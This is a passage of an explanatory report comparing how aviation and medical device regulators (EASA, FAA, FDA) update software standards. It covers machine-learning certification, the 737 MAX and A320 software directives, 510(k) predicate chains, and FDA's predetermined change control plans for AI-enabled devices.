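EASA covered level 1 in 2021 and added level 2 in March 2024. The proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, would extend the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning. EASA can thus revise its concept papers every two or three years, while the committee has yet to finish one edition of its standard. The drawback is that the industry has not agreed to the papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only in components below level B, trained in advance on labelled examples. EASA handles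 early applications case by case, partly through special conditions, which are rules written for one design.

EASA is preparing binding European rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards binding requirements in September 2026.

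FAA prefers to learn from individual projects first. The main example so far is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins replaced a calculation that needed a lot of computing power with a small neural network. The function is only level D, because pilots can ignore its advice. Collins gave FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results. FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. FAA did not relax its standard of assurance for the neural network. The case shows that an agency can approve a new technique years before a consensus standard exists, although a level D advisory function is a much easier case than one that controls the aircraft.

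FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes how the agency plans to turn such cases into general policy. FAA scheduled draft policy documents for the end of 2024 and papers on particular uses of machine learning for early 2026, but gave no date for advisory circulars or the SAE standard. It thought that it and other regulators might have common methods for highly critical systems in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029. It gave lower priority to systems that continue to learn in service.

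### The regulators' doubts about the standard

After ARP6983/ED-324 is published, each regulator will still have to decide whether to accept it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried mainly about whether the standard would be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA has a more basic concern, that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to specify and demonstrate measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the training data cover the conditions in which it will operate.

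The FAA has a good point. In ordinary software, a careful process produces a program that other engineers can check line by line. With a neural network, a team can follow every step correctly and still produce a model that fails on some unusual input, and inspecting the weights will not reveal the flaw. But measurements of the finished model depend on the test data, and only a controlled process can show that those data are representative and that the model never trained on them. A workable standard probably needs both process controls and measurement, with more weight on measurement than DO-178C gives it.

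If the regulators disagreed, manufacturers might have to certify the same system twice, which would be expensive. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit from a single procedure, but their concern is reasonable. Manufacturers avoided that duplication under DO-178C because both regulators accepted the same text.

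If the standard appears at the end of 2026 and the FAA takes as long to recognise it as it took with DO-178C, recognition will come in mid-2028, a little over seven years after the committee's 2021 report described the gaps. It would still leave out levels A and B.

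## Special conditions and emergency directives in aviation

DO-178C can stay the same for many years partly because regulators can deal with urgent or unusual cases separately. When a design uses new technology that the standard doesn't cover, they can write requirements for that design while the manufacturer is still developing it. When an approved aircraft turns out to be unsafe, they can order changes to those already in service. Otherwise, they mostly leave the rules for a design unchanged once its manufacturer has applied for approval.

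### Rules fixed at the date of application

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. The rules the design must meet are its certification basis. In the United States, these are generally the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies, according to eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*.

An application to certify an airliner lasts five years unless the FAA agrees at the start that the project needs longer. A manufacturer that runs out of time can extend its application, but must then meet rules that are at most five years old when the FAA issues the certificate. For example, a company that applied in January 2020 and received its certificate in July 2027 would have to meet the rules of July 2022 or later.

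The freeze means manufacturers don't have to redesign an aircraft halfway through development. They can choose to adopt a newer rule, but must then also adopt any other amendment that the FAA finds directly related.

Once issued, a type certificate has no end date, and a company can build aircraft under it for decades. To impose a new design requirement on designs it has already approved, the FAA has to write a rule that expressly covers them. It did this in 2001, almost five years after a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800. The rule required the makers of most larger jet and turboprop airliners certified since 1958 to review their fuel tanks against current standards and design any necessary changes, generally within 18 months.

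### The changed product rule

Manufacturers often modify an approved design instead of starting a new one. Until the early 1940s, a company that wanted to fit a different engine had to apply for a new certificate and meet current standards. The FAA said in 2000 that this had not been a great burden because the standards changed slowly. Later rules were more lenient, and the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) describes how small changes added up to large differences from the original aircraft. The agency responded in 2000 with the changed product rule.

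Under this rule, a change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* gives three exceptions for large aircraft. The manufacturer can use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the new standard would be impractical or add little to safety.

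The FAA has to judge a change to an aircraft together with earlier relevant changes, which makes it harder to avoid new standards by splitting a large change into small steps. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. But the manufacturer only has to evaluate the change and its effects, not recertify the whole aircraft.

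### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same type certificate, so much of the aircraft could still follow older rules. The FAA also excused Boeing from parts of a newer rule on how an aircraft alerts its crew to faults, after Boeing argued that full compliance would be impractical. The MAX had larger engines, which affected its handling, and Boeing added a software function called MCAS to compensate.

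In both MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off several cockpit warnings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated those warnings when it tested how pilots would respond to MCAS activating by mistake. The pilots in Boeing's tests therefore had an easier problem than the crews of the two aircraft.

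Grandfathering was only part of the cause. MCAS was new, and Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about it. Nobody can show that a modern alerting system would have saved either flight. But the changed product rule made it easier to consider the new software separately from the old cockpit, and the crews had to deal with both at once.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. It gave the FAA two years to begin revising its process for changed designs so that the agency evaluates each change as part of the whole aircraft. It also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after 27 December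 2022.

Boeing was still waiting for approval of two more versions of the MAX when that deadline passed. Congress exempted designs whose makers had applied before the Act, and required Boeing to provide other safety improvements for the MAX instead. Congress also told the FAA to revise the changed product rule, but in August 2026, almost eight years after the first crash, the rule's tests for using older standards were still the same. The latest amendment by then, from February 2024, had only added fuel-efficiency requirements. The FAA can change its practice through guidance in the meantime.

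### Requirements written for one design

The FAA issues special conditions when a design has a novel or unusual feature for which its regulations lack adequate safety standards. A special condition is a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design and must provide the same level of safety as the existing regulations (*What is a special condition?*, Code of Federal Regulations). For example, when a company wanted to fit a small Cessna jet with winglets and a system that actively reduces the load on the wings, the FAA found that its rules did not cover the system and proposed extra standards for that aircraft.

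A special condition adds a missing requirement, whereas the issue papers the FAA used to fill gaps in DO-178B can record how one project will meet an existing requirement. EASA's equivalent of an issue paper is the certification review item, which its *AMC 20-115D* (2017) mentions as a source of guidance on particular software techniques. The FAA publishes special conditions and normally invites comments on them, so other manufacturers can learn much more from them than from issue papers, which are confidential.

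### How project answers became general guidance on multicore processors

Regulators can turn what they learn from individual projects into general guidance without waiting for a new edition of DO-178C. They did so with multicore processors, chips with two or more cores that run programs at the same time. Equipment makers wanted these chips because they were faster and many single-core chips were likely to become obsolete.

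The cores of a multicore processor share memory and internal connections, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another. Suppose a flight control program has to finish its calculation every 10 milliseconds and takes 6 when it runs alone. If programs on the other cores double its running time by making it wait for memory, it will take 12 milliseconds and miss its deadline. Testing the program alone would not reveal the problem.

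The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of regulators from several continents, published the position paper *Multi-core Processors* (CAST-32A) in 2016. The paper notes that DO-178C predates the use of these chips in civil aircraft, and it sets out approaches that regulators had already accepted in projects. Developers who follow it must find every way in which programs on different cores could interfere with each other, show that their protections work, and show that the chip can meet the programs' combined demands.

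CAST-32A was not official policy, and a company had to discuss it with its regulator before relying on it. EASA turned the approach into general guidance in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022). The FAA followed in January 2024 with an advisory circular, *Use of Multi-Core Processors*. Neither document is mandatory.

Guidance followed the CAST-32A paper after about five years in Europe and just over seven in the United States. The FAA's circular has much the same objectives as the paper, so inventing the method does not explain most of the delay. A change in how regulators worked together may explain part of it. According to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, the group has been inactive since October 2016, and regulators now work directly with industry on technical topics.

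CAST-32A did not cover systems that move programs between cores during operation. The 2024 circular still doesn't cover them in general, but it lets developers argue for restricted versions, such as switching between arrangements they have approved in advance. It excludes simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions at once, because regulators and industry don't yet have enough experience with it.

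This seems a good way to handle a technique that companies are only beginning to use. The regulator can require evidence in each project and generalise once it has seen several. The delay also did less harm than a delay in withdrawing an unsafe product would have, because no design could enter service without approval.

### Airworthiness directives

Regulators can issue an airworthiness directive for aircraft already in service, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify a type of aircraft, or to change how crews operate it. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying with the directive, which makes it a much stronger measure than an advisory circular.

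The FAA normally proposes a directive and invites comments before making it final. In an emergency, it can send the directive straight to owners and operators, who have to obey it as soon as they receive it. The FAA then publishes the directive for everyone else and can take comments afterwards. US law allows an agency to skip prior comment for good cause, such as when the delay would be dangerous.

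### The A320 directive of November 2025

Aircraft in the Airbus A320 family have two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which help control pitch and roll. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigators. The nose probably dropped as one ELAC took over from the other.

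NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes official records, reports that the aircraft lost only about 100 feet of altitude. Even so, 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The NTSB learned of the incident that day and opened an investigation on 31 October.

JetBlue's technicians used flight data to trace the fault to the second ELAC and replaced it. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's account of this to the FAA. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that the aircraft was flying again by 5 November. Investigators sent the computers to their manufacturer, Thales, in France, while Airbus examined the design of the control system.

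Late in November, Airbus identified a possible link to L104, a recent version of the ELAC software. On Friday 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls and told airlines to act immediately. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. They warned that, in the worst case, the aircraft could make a movement that exceeded its structural strength.

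EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) took effect at 23:59 UTC on Saturday 29 November. From then on, airlines had to replace L104 with the earlier version, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next flight. They could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to get it to a place where they could do the work.

The recall affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 fleet, according to industry sources cited in Cyprus Mail's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025). About two-thirds were grounded only briefly while engineers reloaded the earlier software. Some older aircraft needed a new computer instead.

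Engineers worked through Friday night. The Standard's *Global airlines race to fix Airbus jets US reports little disruption* reported that the recall halted hundreds of flights in Asia and Europe, but that American, United, Delta, Air India and several other airlines had finished or nearly finished their updates by Saturday. Lufthansa had also done most of its updates, and British Airways needed to update only three aircraft, according to Fortune (2025). Avianca had more difficulty and stopped selling tickets for travel dates until 8 December.

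On Monday 1 December, Airbus (2025) said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work, so more than 98 percent of the 6,000 were ready within three days of the alert. This figure probably overstates the amount of work done, because 6,000 was the number of aircraft that might have been affected. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that only about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft that the directive formally covered in the United States had a configuration that might need a change.

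The regulators completed the normal procedure later. The FAA published its directive on 5 January 2026 and accepted comments until 19 February. EASA consulted on a replacement in April and issued it in July. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) keeps the original requirement, defines the affected computers more precisely and allows airlines to install suitable later versions.

### Why the fleet changed so quickly

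The update lag was about 30 days from the incident to the deadline, and Airbus and the investigators spent almost all of that time finding a possible cause. They could begin at once because aviation has overlapping reporting duties. The NTSB heard of the incident within hours, and the airline reported the failed computer to the FAA. US rules also require manufacturers to report certain defects, including serious flight control faults, within 24 hours. The 24 hours begin only when the manufacturer determines that a defect has occurred, so a slow internal investigation can still delay the report.

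Regulators also knew whom to contact. Every airliner has a registration and a known operator, and the FAA sent its emergency directive to all known US owners and operators. But TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw* (2025) reported that Airbus did not have fully up-to-date information on which software version each aircraft was using. Airbus's first alert did not list the affected aircraft by serial number, so airlines had to identify them themselves over the next 24 hours. At least one large airline also had too few data loaders, the portable devices that engineers use to install the software.

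Airlines could not easily delay compliance because regulators had the power to ground their aircraft. An airline that ignored a manufacturer's advice might save money for a while, but it could not legally carry passengers on an aircraft that missed the directive's deadline. The FAA estimated the labour at three hours, or $255, per aircraft. The true cost was higher because this estimate excludes new computers and cancelled flights, but it was still small compared with the possible loss of an airliner.

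Having an earlier software version to return to probably mattered most. L103+ was already approved and in use, so Airbus did not have to write and test a fix while thousands of aircraft waited. Regulators could also act before anyone had proved the cause, because going back to L103+ took little effort and was unlikely to create a new danger.

The 737 MAX had no earlier software without MCAS for airlines to restore, because MCAS had been part of the aircraft from the beginning. The first crash was on 29 October 2018. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The second crash came in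 March 2019. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing redesigned MCAS and regulators reviewed the work.

The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. It had the same emergency powers in both cases, but grounding aircraft was much more expensive when no repair was ready. A regulator is more likely to act early if manufacturers keep a previous version that customers can safely return to.

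### The software standard after the A320 directive

The directive removed L104 from the affected aircraft but did not change DO-178C, and it is unclear whether a change to the standard would have prevented the fault. Daniels, who co-wrote DO-178C, notes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that engineers have long known that a particle can strike a chip and change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. A companion document to the standard already lists protections, such as storing three copies of an important value and using the two that agree if a particle corrupts the third. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough of these protections, but says that outsiders can only guess.

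Two radiation specialists at the University of Surrey doubt part of Airbus's explanation. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, point out that radiation was normal for that altitude on 30 October. A large solar event on 11 November briefly raised radiation at cruising height to almost ten times its normal level. Dyer has suggested that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system hit the computer instead, according to the Space.com article *Struck by a cosmic ray*. He and Ryden also think current avionics standards don't deal adequately with bursts of solar radiation.

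If Daniels is right, the existing guidance was sound and the developers did not apply it well enough. But other aircraft systems may need stronger protection too if the Surrey researchers are right about the standards. The directive could not settle which view was right because it covered only certain Airbus aircraft and one version of their software. EASA invited reports of similar faults in other products but did not order other manufacturers to look for them.

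## FDA's recognised standards and its comparison with older devices

Airlines replaced the A320's faulty software within days, but aviation regulators can wait years for a committee to finish a technical standard. FDA also depends on such committees. It can adopt a new edition of a standard soon after a committee publishes it, by adding it to a list of recognised standards for medical devices. But the law also lets manufacturers bring a new device to market by comparing it with one that may be decades old.

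### Declarations of conformity

Section 514(c) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress rewrote in 1997, lets FDA recognise all or part of a consensus standard. A manufacturer can then declare that its device conforms to the standard and submit less test data. For example, if a recognised standard describes how to test a wheelchair battery and what result the battery must achieve, the manufacturer can run the test, keep the records and sign the declaration, and FDA generally doesn't ask for the data.

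FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) limits when a manufacturer may declare that its device conforms to a recognised standard. The manufacturer must finish testing before signing the declaration and may not deviate from the recognised text. A false declaration is illegal. If a standard has no pass mark, or lets the manufacturer choose between methods, FDA also expects a summary of the results or the reasons for the choice. Even a valid declaration usually covers only part of what FDA needs to know about a device.

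Recognised standards are optional. A manufacturer can use an unrecognised standard, or depart from a recognised one, but then it can't submit a declaration of conformity and should supply the underlying data.

FDA can also recognise a standard without the parts it disagrees with. FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) explains that the agency lists the clauses it does not recognise and gives its reasons. It may reject a method because it is scientifically unacceptable, impossible to carry out or in conflict with a regulation. The FAA did something similar when it added its own conditions to DO-331, but FDA lists its exceptions clause by clause in a public database.

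### How an entry moves to a new edition

FDA recognises a specific edition of a standard and decides separately whether to recognise the next. When it recognises a new edition, it can set a transition period in which it accepts declarations of conformity to either edition. After that period ends, it no longer accepts declarations to the old edition in new submissions.

FDA's list includes a guide to agile software development, in which programmers work in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation published the guide as TIR45 in 2012 (entry 13-36) and issued a new edition in 2023 (entry 13-143). FDA will accept declarations of conformity to the 2012 edition until 2 July 2028, about five years after the new edition came out, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

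FDA sets the length of each transition by weighing the harm from delay against the difficulty of the change. If a change addresses an urgent public health problem, FDA can shorten the transition or skip it. A new edition of a standard generally doesn't affect a submission already under review, although FDA may ask the manufacturer to respond to a new safety issue. Devices already on the market keep their approval.

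FDA can change these dates, as NIST has changed its own. In August 2026 FDA extended the transition for version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws.

FDA's list of recognised standards has well over 1,000 entries. FDA announces changes in numbered batches, and the last three came out in June 2025, February 2026 and August 2026. The August batch, in FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), replaced 29 standards with newer versions, withdrew two without replacement and added 35 that FDA had not recognised before. Most of the additions were dental standards. A newly recognised standard can be decades old, as with one for the instruments dentists use to scrape teeth, which dates from 1995.

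### Why recognition is faster than rulemaking

Anyone can ask FDA to recognise a standard, and the agency must by law decide within 60 days. If it agrees, it adds the standard to its online database, and manufacturers can declare conformity to it straight away. The official notice follows in the next batch and takes effect on publication. FDA accepts comments on the list at any time, but it can change the list without first proposing the change and answering comments.

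The sixth edition of ISO 10993-1, the main standard for checking whether a device's materials could harm the body, came out in November 2025. FDA's notice recognising it was due for publication on 24 August 2026, about nine months later. The same interval was about five months for a standard on labels and instructions.

FDA can move this quickly largely because recognising a standard does not oblige anyone to use it. Manufacturers switch editions because a declaration of conformity saves them from assembling more data and waiting while FDA examines it, which is probably enough incentive for most of them. This incentive would be weaker if FDA did not review devices before they went on sale.

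The 2026 quality system regulation works differently, because it makes ISO 13485 compulsory.

| | Recognised standard | ISO 13485 in the quality system regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Nobody | Every manufacturer the regulation covers |
| How FDA adopts a new edition | Database entry, then a notice | Amendment of the regulation |
| Recent example | ISO 10993-1: nine months from publication to notice | 2016 edition: four years from FDA's proposal to the effective date |
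| Status of the old edition | FDA accepts declarations until the transition ends | Legally required until FDA amends the regulation |

Suppose ISO publishes a new edition of ISO 13485 in January 2030, FDA proposes to adopt it a year later, and the process again takes four years. US law would then require the 2016 text until January 2035. Manufacturers that sell abroad would probably have to adopt the new edition sooner, since ISO gave companies three years to move to the 2016 edition.

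A company could satisfy both editions at once if the new one only added requirements. If it dropped or changed any, FDA would still require the company to meet the old ones. FDA adopted ISO 13485 to remove this same duplication.

### IEC 62304

FDA can only recognise standards that committees have finished, however fast its recognition process is. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, in 2006 and amended it in 2015. FDA recognises the amended version.

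IEC 62304 does for medical software roughly what DO-178C does for aircraft software. It covers planning, design, testing, maintenance and the handling of reported problems. Manufacturers assign their software to class A, B or C according to the harm a failure could cause. Class C, where a failure could cause death or serious injury, requires the most work.

Work on a second edition was under way by October 2014. IEC and ISO ran the project jointly, and CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, voted in parallel. IEC's members approved a draft in late 2019, but it failed in ISO and CENELEC, according to a note from the committee's officers in IEC's *Health software* (2021). A task group worked through the objections, and the committee held another vote from January to March 2021. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reports that the project's status was "withdrawn" by the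 turn of the year.

Christian Kaestner, who has worked on the standard since 2013, attributes the failure to a lack of consensus among the main stakeholders. He said this in a webinar partly transcribed in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*. The proposed scope probably made agreement harder, because the draft extended the standard from medical devices to all health software, including products that device regulators do not cover. It had to suit both infusion pump manufacturers and fitness app developers.

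The committee has started again from a short design specification that a majority of national committees accepted in advance. It keeps the wider scope and replaces the three classes with two levels. The first draft, circulated in 2025, drew about 1,500 comments. In Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, Kaestner estimates that discussing each comment for five minutes would take three people a combined 47 working days.

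In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a second draft of the new edition within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, about 15 years after work began. The committee behind the 2021 draft advised countries to wait at least three years after publication before making the new edition compulsory. If that advice still applies, some manufacturers could still be following the 2006 edition and its 2015 amendment in 2032.

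The delay matters less than it appears from these dates, because IEC 62304 mostly describes the work to do and leaves the technical methods open. FDA can also fill gaps in other ways. For example, it has recognised the guide to agile development and rewritten its own guidance on the software documents that manufacturers submit. A new edition may not help much with machine learning. IntuitionLabs reports that the guidance on AI in the July 2026 working draft was in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

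### Clearance by comparison with an older device

Most devices that FDA reviews before sale reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), named after a section of the same Act. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. FDA then clears the device for sale, often without a clinical trial. In 2017 it cleared 3,173 devices this way, 82 percent of the devices it cleared or approved that year.

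A predicate has no expiry date. It can be a device from before 28 May 1976, when Congress first gave FDA broad powers over devices, or one that FDA has cleared since. By law, a device cannot be a predicate if FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it to be adulterated or misbranded, but a device that its manufacturer recalled voluntarily still can.

A new device may have to pass modern tests even if its predicate is old. A device that FDA cleared partly on the basis of a declaration of conformity to a standard can still be a predicate after that standard has lost recognition. But FDA will not accept a declaration to the withdrawn standard for the new device and will probably recommend the current edition. For example, a new heart monitor can cite a 20-year-old predicate and still have to pass modern electrical safety tests. The comparison is a weaker check on properties that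 standards measure badly, such as how well an implant will work after ten years in a patient.

### Chains of predicates

Each cleared device can become a predicate for the next, so small differences can add up over many generations. The FAA has to consider a change to an aircraft together with earlier relevant changes, whereas the FDA compares a device with the predicate its manufacturer chose.

A hip implant called the ASR is the best-known example. Its metal ball moved in a metal cup, and wear released metal particles into the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled it in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. Roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In a 2013 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of one version through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy did not have to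 run a clinical trial of the new combination of parts.

Surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse has a similar history. In 2017 Carl Heneghan and colleagues reported in *BMJ Open* that the clearances of 61 mesh devices ultimately rested on equivalence to a very small number of older products. FDA warned in July 2011 that serious complications were not rare when surgeons inserted mesh through the vagina to treat prolapse. It moved these products to its highest risk class in January 2016, which required manufacturers to provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. In April 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling them. FDA can close off a whole line of predicates, but in this case it took almost eight years from the 2011 warning.

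These cases show how a weak design can spread, but not how often it happens. A 2023 study in *JAMA* by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues examined recalls in FDA's most serious class, for defects that could cause death or serious injury. Devices were about six times as likely to have such a recall if a predicate had also had one. Some of this association may exist because certain types of device are more dangerous. Still, it suggests that FDA should look closely at a predicate's safety record.

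### The ten-year proposal

In November 2018 FDA announced that almost 20 percent of current 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old. It said this did not make the devices unsafe, but worried that some types of device were not improving. It considered naming the devices that relied on these older predicates, hoping this would push manufacturers towards newer ones. In January 2019 it asked the public whether to do this and whether ten years was the right limit.

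Industry groups, including the trade association AdvaMed, objected that a predicate's age does not make it unsafe. A device that doctors have used for 20 years has a longer record than one that came out last year, and its faults are more likely to be known. A public list could also lead patients to distrust sound products.

The industry's objection is largely right about safety. A ten-year limit would also have done little to break up long chains. If every device cited a predicate exactly ten years old, a 2026 device's chain could still reach back to 1976 in five steps. But the objection does not address FDA's concern about stagnation, because a device with an excellent record can still be worse than what engineers could now build. Hospitals might reasonably want to know which products relied on such old predicates.

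FDA returned to the subject in September 2023 with draft guidance that set no age limit. It advised manufacturers to choose predicates that had performed at least as well as expected, had no unresolved safety problems from their design or use, and had no design-related recall. It also asked them to explain their choice in the public summary of the submission. These criteria fit the evidence better than an age limit does, but guidance is not binding on manufacturers.

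FDA has also tried to make the comparison less important. Since 2019, manufacturers of certain well-understood devices, such as urinary catheters and metal bone screws, have been able to show that a product meets FDA's performance criteria instead of testing it against a predicate. FDA often takes the test methods from recognised standards and can raise the criteria by revising its guidance. But the route is voluntary, so a manufacturer whose product would fail the newer criteria can still compare it with an old device.

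## FDA's predetermined change control plans

FDA usually reviews a device once, before it goes on sale, and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* contrasts this with AI-enabled devices, which manufacturers expect to keep changing. For example, a company that collects more X-rays can retrain the model that reads them to make it more accurate. But if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company generally needs a new 510(k) clearance first. For the highest-risk devices, which go through a stricter review called premarket approval, it needs a supplement to the original approval. A company that retrained its model every three months could need four submissions a year.

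In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release any change that follows the plan without another submission.

### From discussion paper to statute

FDA introduced predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them a clear legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has cleared or approved. FDA may also require performance standards for the changes, labelling that reflects them, and notification if the changed device does not work as intended.

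FDA's detailed advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers AI-enabled devices and followed a draft of April 2023. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found few differences between the two versions. The most noticeable is the title, which now refers to AI in general instead of only machine learning. FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The reissued version (FDA, 2025) still recommends a three-part plan.

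The first final guidance came more than five and a half years after the discussion paper, but manufacturers did not have to wait for it because FDA was already reviewing plans. FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that section 515C was in effect and covered every type of device. FDA published separate draft guidance for all device types in August 2024, and its final version is on the priority list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

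Regulators in other countries are adopting the idea. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum completed a document on how agencies can write their own rules for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The document covers only software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

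The same month, FDA (2026) asked the public how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The PCCP guidance applies to these devices but gives no advice specific to them. Pass marks are probably harder to set for a device that produces free text, because two very different answers can both be acceptable.

### The three parts of a plan

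The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes. It suggests three kinds:

- The manufacturer retrains the model on new data of the same type to improve its accuracy.
- The device accepts new inputs, such as images from another company's scanner or the patient's age.
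- The device gets better at handling a particular group of patients within the population FDA has already authorised.

In the description, the manufacturer also states how often it expects to make updates and whether every device will get the same ones. A hospital's copy of the software could, for example, adapt to that hospital's patients. The software may also make the changes automatically as it learns from use, although FDA suggests limiting how far such updates can go.

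The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four subjects.

The manufacturer first describes its data management, including how it will collect new cases and establish the correct answer for each, perhaps by asking several radiologists. It also explains how it will keep the test cases away from the people developing the model, because a model can do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. Test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases.

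The section on retraining lists which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a sign that incoming images have started to differ from the old ones.

The section on performance evaluation sets out the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks. The manufacturer should compare the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. It also has to consider whether an improvement in one measurement has made another unacceptably worse.

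Finally, the update procedures describe how the manufacturer will deliver the new version to users, what it will tell them and how it will watch for problems. FDA asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for going back to an earlier version. Airlines could repair the A320 fleet in days largely because they could go back to an earlier version of the software.

The third part of the plan, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, one update might make X-ray-reading software raise fewer false alarms, and another might let it accept less sharp images from a cheaper machine. Each might be safe alone, but together they could cause the software to miss faint abnormalities.

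If FDA and the manufacturer can't resolve a problem with the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised. Once FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer generally needs a new submission to amend it.

### Changes that need a new submission

By law, a change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA also generally expects the device's indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, to stay the same, because it thinks it would struggle to judge in advance whether most changes to them would be safe. It may make exceptions, such as letting a manufacturer name another compatible device.

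The guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, four of which are in this table:

| Device | Change made under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
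| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Also detecting air around a collapsed lung |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for patients with a particular condition | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The new function in the feeding tube example is as accurate as the existing one, but it still needs a submission because the plan didn't include it. In the ventilator example, the plan included the change, but the manufacturer still has to make a submission because it could not follow the test method it had promised to use.

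### When a retrained model misses its pass mark

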